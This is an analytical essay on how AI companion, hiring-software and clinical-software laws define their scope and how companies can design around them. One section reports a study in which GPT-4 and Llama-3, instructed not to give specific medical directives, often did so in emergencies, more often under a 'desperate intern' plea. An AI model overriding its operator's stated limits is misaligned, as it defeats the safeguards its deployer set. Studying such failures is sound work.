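Most bills modeled on New York's law copied its element about unprompted emotional questions. Gluck and Fryc note that the Virginia bill (HB 635) and the Tennessee bills (SB 1700 and HB 1946) did not require the questions to be emotion-based. Under the New York wording, a company could replace "How are you coping?" with "What did you do today?" and argue that the new question isn't emotional. Under the Virginia and Tennessee bills, either question would have counted if nothing the user wrote had prompted it. A company would have had to remove all unprompted questions to avoid the element, including a writing assistant's offer to draft the next chapter. The broader wording is therefore harder to avoid, but it also covers more harmless products, which only the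 definition's other elements would keep out of the law.

A Utah bill (HB 286) added a user threshold. It defined a "covered chatbot" as one that gives human-like responses, is likely to have minors among its users and has at least one million monthly active users. A companion app with 900,000 monthly active users would fall outside that definition, even if those users relied on it heavily.

### Twelve state laws

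*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that companion chatbot laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii by September 2026. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

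Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have human traits and sustain relationships, but those in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Connecticut cover bots that simulate human conversation and interaction. A company can hardly remove conversation from a chatbot, so these definitions are very hard to avoid by redesigning the product. They would also cover many ordinary business tools, so every state except Hawaii has exceptions. Connecticut also bars companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm minors in specified ways.

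A company needs to qualify for only one exclusion to be exempt from such a law. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has nine. One exempts a program "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic", which the maker of a chatbot for people going through a breakup might claim. A draft of Colorado's law had a similar exemption but limited it to chatbots that cannot produce sexually explicit content or maintain a dialogue about suicide. In *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026), the think tank Future of Privacy Forum asked the state to clarify what counts as a narrow topic.

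Idaho also exempts voice-activated assistants for consumer devices, without California's condition that they form no relationship. Another exclusion covers services open only to people who have a "commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement with the operator". The legislature probably had corporate customers in mind, but the operator of a companion app that admits only paying subscribers could argue that each subscription is a commercial agreement. A comparable argument would be difficult in Colorado. Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a service is "accessible to the general public" even if it requires a subscription or sits behind a paywall.

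An operator may also be able to avoid particular duties while its product remains covered. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) limits its special protections for minors to "minor account holders", so its bans on unpredictable rewards and sexual content don't protect a 14-year-old who chats as a guest. Guest access makes it harder to remember users and charge them, so a companion company would lose revenue by relying on it, while a company whose general assistant already allows guests would lose none.

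### Chatbots housed within another service

The exclusion that drew the most criticism exempts a chatbot built into another app, website or program "that is not a conversational AI service", in Idaho's wording. This phrase most naturally describes the surrounding program, so a chatbot inside a photo-sharing app is exempt because the app itself is not a conversational AI service. If the phrase described the chatbot instead, the clause would exempt only chatbots that the law already did not cover.

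If the full companion from the previous section moved from its own app to a tab in that photo-sharing app, its operator would no longer have to provide a crisis protocol under Idaho's law. The companion would still remember the user's divorce and ask about it every morning, and the harm would be unchanged. A start-up would find it hard to qualify for the same exclusion by adding a calendar to its companion app, since a program that people open mainly to talk to a chatbot would still be a conversational service. The exclusion is therefore most useful to companies that already own popular apps of another kind.

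Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that this carve-out appeared in bills in Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, but not in a similar bill in Georgia. All six bills resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added new carve-outs. The outlet noted that the embedded-service clause could exempt popular chatbots from Meta and Google.

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, called the bills part of a "well-documented playbook" in which technology lobbyists give legislators fully written bills and use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers on individual provisions and is "consistent on what they want to see". Google and the bills'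 sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the carve-outs.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative among the supporters who testified and lists no opponents. Google's involvement and the shared wording make some coordination likely, but they don't establish who wrote the carve-out.

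The clause fared differently in each state:

| State | What happened to the carve-out | Main definition |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Survived | Primarily simulates human conversation |
| Nebraska | Survived | Primarily simulates human conversation |
| Colorado | House removed it; Senate committee added a narrower one | Primarily simulates human conversation |
| Hawaii | Removed | New York's three-part test |
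| Georgia | Added in a House committee version, then removed | New York's three-part test |

Nebraska's original bill, LB 1185, had stalled by March, but its text became law in April as part of LB 525, which also regulates the sale of farm data. Arizona was not among the twelve states with laws by September.

Colorado's bill originally contained the broad version of the clause, but Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, did not. In May a Senate committee approved Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which exempts embedded features except those that are designed to simulate emotional companionship or belong to a social media platform. It would exempt a writing helper in a word processor but not a virtual friend in a social network. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service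 Operator Requirements* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill with committee and floor amendments, so the narrower exemption is probably in the Act that the governor signed on 29 May.

Hawaii's first draft, Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contradicted itself. It expressly covered chatbots integrated into social media platforms and other apps, but excluded features within other apps. A later version, Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001 HD1* (2026), resolved the conflict in the companies' favour by dropping the passage that covered integrated chatbots. Negotiators from the two chambers then discarded the whole definition. Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists the change from "conversational artificial intelligence services" to "AI companion" but doesn't explain it.

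The Hawaii Legislature's final text drops the list of exclusions that companies with large apps could have used, so a companion inside a social network is covered if it meets New York's three-part test. But any company can now avoid the definition by removing its companion's unprompted emotional questions, which would have made no difference under the original bill.

Georgia made a similar exchange. Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to SB 540*, the House committee's version, covered any chatbot "capable of sustaining a relationship or simulated companionship across multiple interactions" and contained the embedded-service carve-out. Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540*, the version that passed, omits the carve-out and replaces the capability test with New York's three elements. It also loosens the customer service exclusion by changing one word. The committee version exempted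 a customer service bot that sustains no relationship "and" is not designed to elicit emotional attachment, while the final version says "or". A bank's bot that chats with the same customer for months is now exempt if the bank didn't design it to elicit attachment.

Industry still objected to Georgia's SB 540, but the governor signed it. In its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026), the trade association CCIA called phrases such as "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" open-ended and subjective, and warned that they could cover businesses that should be outside the law.

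### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI made the best-known product change under legal pressure. Several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters. On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after California's governor signed SB 243, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit such chat to two hours a day until then. It offered them other formats, including Stories, in which a user picks characters and a genre and makes choices as the plot unfolds.

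Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. The decision did not take the platform outside California's SB 243, because adults could still chat with the characters. SB 243 did not require the change either, since it allows companion chatbots for minors if the operator provides the required notices and safeguards. The lawsuits and the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors that senators had introduced the day before, are likelier causes than any legal definition.

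For teenagers whose age the company identifies correctly, the change removed the feature most closely tied to the alleged harm, a character that will respond to anything the user confides. A story with set choices gives much less room for confiding, though a child can still return every day to a favourite character. The change doesn't protect teenagers whom the age checks mistake for adults. Others may have switched to another companion app or a general assistant, in which case the harm continued there. Measuring the net effect would require data on teenagers' use of all chatbots before and after the change, because use of Character.AI would fall whether teenagers stopped using chatbots or switched to others.

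In January 2026, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but it kept its general assistant available to them. A teenager who had been confiding in a character on Instagram could continue with the assistant in the same app. Once Idaho's law takes effect in July 2027, its exemption would, on the natural reading, cover both the character and the assistant, because Instagram is not a conversational AI service.

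## Hiring software: New York City's test of how much a tool decides

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software only if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Coverage therefore depends on how the customer uses the product, whereas under companion chatbot laws it usually depends on the product itself. Two employers can buy the same résumé-scoring program and only one of them will need an audit. An employer can also stop being covered by changing how it uses the program, even if the software stays the same.

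### Audits and notices

New York's City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law covers a tool only if it meets all of these conditions. The tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and it must issue a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The employer must use that output to substantially assist or replace human judgment when screening applicants for a job or employees for promotion.

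An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. These applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Where a tool selects people, the ratio is

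impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.979. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

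### Sole factor, heaviest factor or veto

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" in a final rule in April 2023. An employer meets the test if it does any one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factor
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

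This part of the definition covers a tool that meets any one of three conditions, so avoiding it means removing all three. That is normally expensive, but here all three concern the role of the score in the employer's own procedure, which a manager can change with a memo. In the cost model, removing them costs almost nothing.

Suppose an employer decides whom to interview by combining a program's score for each applicant's résumé, a recruiter's rating and a writing test score. The law covers the program if its score counts for 60 percent of the total and the other two count for 20 percent each, but not if each counts for a third.

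| Applicant | Program | Recruiter | Writing test | Weights 60/20/20 (covered) | Equal weights (not covered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 70 | 70 | 46, rejected | 56.7, rejected |
| Ben | 45 | 75 | 75 | 57, rejected | 65, interview |
| Chloe | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70, interview | 63.3, interview |

The new weights help Ben but not Ana. Without the program, she would have averaged 70 and got an interview, so its score kept her from getting one under both the old and new weights. Under the new weights, the employer needs no audit and does not have to tell her about the program.

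A program can also have more influence than the other criteria when all are weighted equally. If nearly every applicant gets between 68 and 72 from the recruiter and on the writing test, while the program's scores range from 10 to 95, the program determines almost the whole ranking. The rule does not define "weighted". The city could argue that it refers to actual influence, but the more natural reading is the percentage the employer assigned.

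In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the page for the first draft of the rule, the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could use two automated tools with equal weight and neither would be covered. By the same logic, if an employer split the 60 percent score into two scores of 30 percent, one for skills and one for "fit", and gave the recruiter's rating the other 40 percent, neither score would be covered.

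Employers have more difficulty staying outside the law when the program works alone at an early stage. In an example from the city's rule, an employer that uses a tool only to screen résumés, before people make the final choice, needs an audit. The first condition probably also applies if a program ranks 1,000 applicants and recruiters read only the top 50, because the ranking was the only thing anyone considered about the other 950. The employer might still say that the program rejected nobody.

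### How the wording narrowed

The Council's phrase "substantially assist" could have covered all these examples. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's first proposal, in September 2022, replaced it with the three conditions. The third was broader than it is now, because it applied when an employer used the output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The department's revised proposal in December, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), dropped "or modify", and the final rule did not restore it. A law firm's summary of the final rule in the National Law Review still included the deleted words.

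The department said it had modified the definition "to ensure it is focused" after comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, but it did not say which of them had asked for this. Commenters on the first draft included the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the Society for Human Resource Management, and HireVue, which sells video interviewing and assessment software. HireVue criticised the law's "one size fits all" approach. The deletion went against advocates such as the Civil Liberties Union, which wanted a broader definition that matched the statute.

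Workday, the recruiting software company that later promoted a "controlling" factor test, also commented on the rule. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) lists Workday's letter, which dates from January 2023, a month after the department dropped the words.

The final rule broadened another element of the definition by removing a requirement about testing. Both drafts had covered a tool only if its developers refined it through cross-validation or by using training and testing data, which are standard ways to check that a model works on new cases. A vendor could have tried to avoid the definition by skipping the check, which would have given employers a less reliable product. A computer must still identify at least some of the inputs or their relative importance, so the law still doesn't cover a points system that a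 manager designs entirely by hand.

The "simplified output" element may give employers another way to avoid the law, though only in theory. An employer could have a language model write a paragraph about each applicant instead of giving a score, then argue that the summary is neither a prediction nor a classification. But a paragraph that calls someone a weak candidate is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

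### When reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in pilots long before employers used software to rank résumés. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Automation bias also matters for rules that exempt clinical software because a doctor can review its advice, and for arguments that having a human reviewer puts a system outside the EU AI Act.

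In the hiring example, the recruiter's rating is supposed to be independent of the program. If the recruiter sees the program's score of 45 for Ben before reading his résumé, she may look for weaknesses and rate him 55 instead of 75. His combined mark under equal weights falls from 65 to 58.3, and he loses his interview. The program's official share is still one third, but it has also influenced the recruiter's third. The September 2022 draft would arguably have covered this, because the output modified a person's conclusion. Under the final rule, the employer can say that the program didn't overrule anyone.

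The number of applications makes this worse, because recruiters with little time for each one have a strong reason to trust the score. NYU Langone Health told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, and that it needed data analytics to process them. Spending five minutes on each application would take about 30,700 hours, a year's full-time work for roughly fifteen recruiters.

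Employers reply that many tools are only advisory. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, argues that a company can properly consider itself outside the city law if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. This is a fair reading of the rule. A recruiter who reads every application and often disagrees with the score has not handed the decision to a machine, and the exemption gives employers a reason to have recruiters work that way. Human judgment can be prejudiced too, as HireVue told the department, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

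An employer could test whether its tool is advisory by hiding the score from recruiters for a random half of the applicants. If recruiters advance 40 percent of low-scoring applicants when they can't see the score and 10 percent when they can, the tool is changing their decisions. High agreement between recruiters and the tool would prove little on its own, because recruiters might have rejected the same weak applications without seeing the score. The law does not require this test, so an employer can call its tool advisory without knowing whether it is.

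### The missing audits

Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for them in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 391, 267 were advertising jobs in the city at the time, and 14 of those had posted an audit.

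These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, be keeping its audit private, or have published one where the students did not find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Most of the sample was employers that recruit Cornell students, so it may not represent lower-paid work. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

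Consumer Reports, working with the researchers, emailed the employers to check the results, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

That last employer comes closest to a documented redesign in the study, but it left the tool out altogether, and the only evidence is the company's own account. The study does not identify any employer that lowered a score's weight to avoid the definition. The 23 replies show how employers classified themselves, and all, some or none of them may be right. One employer hedged by publishing an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption because the law also covers a score that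 is the heaviest factor.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths line. But these audits may not be representative, because employers choose whether to publish and a bad result can help someone sue them. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors told them that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths line. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. If these accounts are right, those clients broke the law.

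Publication therefore adds to the cost of complying. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. If an employer that publishes nothing sees a 2 percent chance of paying that much, its expected fine is about $11,000, far less than a large discrimination suit might cost. The researchers proposed that the law instead cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, whatever role the employer says it plays. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by giving a score less weight, but they would also have to get audits of scores that recruiters barely look at.

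### How the city enforced the law

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

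The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. All 32 companies had published audits, so they had already accepted that the law might apply to them. The comparison therefore shows that the department checked those audits poorly, but not how many employers that published no audit were wrongly treating themselves as exempt.

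The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This reply is weak because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to complain. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations, which could show how an employer weighs a score. But it declined to create a process for finding unreported violations, so inspectors may seldom visit the employers whose status is most uncertain. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

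### Colorado's lower bar

Colorado chose a broader test in its AI Act of 2024. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the Act regulated AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, medical care and other services. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The program that kept Ana from getting an interview would meet that test even if its score had a weight of one third or less. An employer could have avoided the definition only by making the score incapable of changing the result, and would then have had little reason to buy the program.

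Nobody learned whether employers would have done so. The legislature delayed the Act from February to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and that the original Act never took effect.

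Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. According to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the decision, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A score worth a third of the total should easily qualify. An employer that wanted to avoid the law would have to argue that its tool's score hardly mattered, and the "de minimis" standard sets no percentage that the employer could stay just below.

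Colorado's new law keeps a broad scope but requires less of the companies it covers. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the 2024 Act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises the remaining duties, which concern transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. Colorado's law would give Ana rights that she lacks under New York City's, but it would not require the employer to prevent the program from discriminating against her.

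## Clinical software: when all the conditions must be met to escape regulation

Unlike New York City's hiring law, which covers a program once it has enough influence over a decision, American medical device law covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease unless the software qualifies for an exclusion. One exclusion, for software that advises doctors, requires a product to meet all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added that section in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Developers want to qualify because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to clear or approve a device before anyone can sell it.

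### The four conditions

The agency interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Software is exempt only if its maker intends all of the following:

- **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
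- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- **Support:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- **Review:** it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

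A single potassium result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Exempt software may use a radiologist's written report on a scan, but not the scan itself. To meet the support condition, the software should offer options and leave the judgment to the professional. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device. So is software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

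### Why "and" has the opposite effect here

A companion app could fall outside New York's Article 47 by losing any one of three features, but clinical software must meet all four conditions in the Cures Act to escape regulation. Failing any one condition keeps it regulated, so this conjunctive exclusion has the same logical effect as a disjunctive definition, under which any one of several features is enough for a product to be regulated.

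Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and names a single diagnosis without giving reasons. Switching from the X-rays to radiologists' reports might cost its developer $3 million in engineering and lost sales. Offering a list of possible diagnoses might cost $0.1 million, and explaining the basis for them $0.4 million. The developer would have to make all three changes to escape regulation, at a total cost of $3.5 million, so it will accept regulation if FDA review costs $2 million. If Congress had joined the conditions with "or", the developer could have escaped regulation by making only the $0.1 million change.

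However, the cost depends on how many conditions a product already meets. A program that reads written records and gives doctors a ranked list of treatments may fail only the review condition, so its developer can qualify for the exclusion by spending $0.4 million. Qualifying therefore costs much less for software that works from text, including many tools built on language models, than for software that interprets scans.

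Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation. After notice and a comment period, the secretary can issue an order finding that a software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The order depends on the likely harm, regardless of the software's features or its developer's motives.

### Showing doctors the reasons

Two of the FDA's examples show how developers can meet the review condition. Both programs rank authorised treatments, one for depression and one for cancer, by comparing a patient's diagnosis and demographics with outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the drugs' labels. The cancer program does all this and is exempt, although the two could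 use the same ranking algorithm.

Such disclosure may reduce harm. An oncologist who sees that the studies included nobody over 80 can discount the ranking for a patient of 85, but the disclosure makes no difference if she is behind schedule and picks the drug at the top. The guidance takes automation bias into account and notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. But the condition is about what the software enables doctors to do, and developers do not have to show that doctors do it.

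There is some evidence that developers aim for the exclusion. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) quotes an account of Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that alerts staff to possible sepsis. According to that account, the team worked closely with regulatory officials to ensure the system qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The quotation doesn't show whether the team changed any feature, so it is better evidence of the aim than of a redesign. The FDA's guidance now lists software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as a device, so a similar product would probably not qualify for the exclusion today.

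Other companies choose products that are unlikely to count as medical devices. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies were focusing on work such as administration until the agency clarified its requirements. A hospital billing assistant poses little risk of the harm that device law targets, because it doesn't diagnose anyone.

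### Human reviewers and risk

Crootof and colleagues treat the exclusion as a case of regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer can avoid costly rules by keeping a person in the decision. They point out that the statute requires only that the designer intend a human to be involved, even if the software can work without one. Their argument implies that a human reviewer can change a product's legal class without changing its risk.

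For example, a program might recommend the wrong drug for 4 patients in 100. If doctors catch three of the four errors, their review cuts the risk by three quarters. If they approve every recommendation, the risk is the same as with no reviewer, but the program can still be exempt if it showed them the reasons for its recommendations. Crootof and colleagues also warn that adding a person can introduce new errors, such as when a system hands over a task badly. They call it a trap to assume that pairing people with machines combines the strengths of both.

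Liability gives developers a second reason to keep a doctor formally in charge. If a doctor follows a mistaken recommendation, a court is more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer, although the law here is unsettled. IDx-DR gives diagnoses without human intervention, so its maker carries malpractice insurance.

European data protection law is stricter about human involvement. It imposes extra duties on decisions "based solely on automated processing", which also encourages companies to add a reviewer. But official guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, though some scholars think even a nominal reviewer would satisfy the law's wording. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role, and then to design rules for the person and the machine as one system.

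### Language models told to stay within the conditions

A developer could try to meet the support condition by instructing a language model not to give directives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that, because the FDA had not authorised it, it could only support a professional's judgment and must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

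The researchers then asked each model for advice on preventive care, and then on an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, for 25 emergency answers per model. All 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama-3's (52 percent) were device-like, meaning they gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that the instructions ruled out. None of the final answers on preventive care were device-like, although Llama-3 sometimes began one that was and then replaced it with a refusal.

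Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions left the overall emergency rates unchanged. The researchers also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. With the short instructions, 80 percent of GPT-4's answers to this plea and 36 percent of Llama-3's were device-like. With the added examples, GPT-4's share fell to 68 percent and Llama-3's rose to 76 percent. Both models had already broken the rules when asked directly, without the plea.

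Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because in their table of selected answers Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a stroke, and aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. But even good advice can breach the conditions. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would not have named an urgent treatment when a doctor asked for one.

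No known study has repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. The experiment also judged outputs against non-binding guidance, whereas a product's legal class depends on its maker's intent. A developer could argue that its instructions to the model prove its intent, but that argument would be weaker if its own tests showed that the model ignored them.

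The makers of general chatbots don't need the exclusion. Weissman and colleagues explain that most language models carry a disclaimer against medical use, so the FDA does not regulate them as devices. A general chatbot can therefore give patients, without regulation, the same advice that would make software sold for that purpose a device. The disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, and the harm that remains may be high.

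Critics want the FDA to look past such disclaimers. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, which would make it an unregulated medical device. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) makes a similar case for regulating language models that perform therapy-like functions.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

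The statute's four conditions have not changed since 2016, but the FDA has changed how it reads them. Under its September 2022 guidance, a product counted as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single answer instead of a list of options. Software for time-critical decisions also did not qualify for the exclusion, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* noted.

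The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it with a minor correction later that month. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. The FDA still considers software that gives a single answer a device, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also deleted the passage on risk scores and now gives several scores as examples of products it will leave alone.

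| Software for doctors | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked treatment options with reasons | Exempt | Exempt |
| Score for future heart risk, from records and blood tests | Device | Device, but no enforcement |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| Score for heart risk in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
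| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

The revision mainly removed products from FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger identified no product that it newly subjected to oversight. They found that its disclosure requirements were also less demanding, which helps companies with complex or secret algorithms. For developers, non-enforcement has the same practical result as an exemption, but the FDA can end non-enforcement without waiting for Congress.

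The new examples also leave some boundaries unclear. The FDA will regulate a forecast of heart trouble within 24 hours as a device, while a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can escape enforcement. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the line falls between such periods. A developer might therefore present a 24-hour forecast as a 30-day one, although a doctor who saw a very high score might still act that afternoon. This loophole is so far only hypothetical.

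The limit on how often software may take measurements is similarly unclear. Hourly oxygen readings form a pattern, so they fail the inputs condition, but software can analyse a hospital patient's daily blood tests and remain exempt. A developer whose software is close to the limit could qualify by using fewer readings, but this might make the software's predictions worse.

### Wellness products and the wording of claims

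The Cures Act separately excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. Under its "general wellness" policy, the FDA also chooses not to regulate low-risk products, including wearable sensors. Whether a product qualifies can depend on what the company claims about it.

In a 2025 warning letter, the FDA rejected WHOOP's claim that its wristband's blood pressure estimates were a wellness feature, saying that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The agency abandoned that position in its wellness guidance of January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger report that a product may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose if it is non-invasive and uses no technology that needs specific controls to be safe. Its maker must also not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for an authorised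 device. The product must not prompt specific clinical action, and it may mimic clinical values only if they have been validated.

This exclusion also applies only when all its conditions are met, but most of them are easy to meet because they concern wording. If a watch displays "You have hypertension, ask your doctor about medication", the company is making a medical claim. With the same sensor and reading, it could instead say that the result is outside the user's wellness range and that seeing a health professional may be helpful, provided the notice doesn't call the result abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why. In that respect, designing around the rule makes the product less protective.

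Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature did not require an FDA submission. That classification is Dexcom's own, and there is no sign that the company removed a medical function to reach it.

The new policy may be fairer to small companies. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, cautious small firms used to ask the FDA about products similar to those of large technology companies, and the agency told them that theirs were devices.

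### The case for the exclusion

Many exempt programs do simple, useful tasks, such as warning doctors that two drugs interact, flagging a duplicate test or reminding them that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. If each needed FDA review, hospitals would have fewer of them, and patients would suffer errors that an alert could have prevented. The exclusion also gives developers a reason to tell doctors what data a program uses and how well it performed in tests. This makes it more like the sugar levy than Article 47, because developers avoid regulation by making a change that can itself reduce harm.

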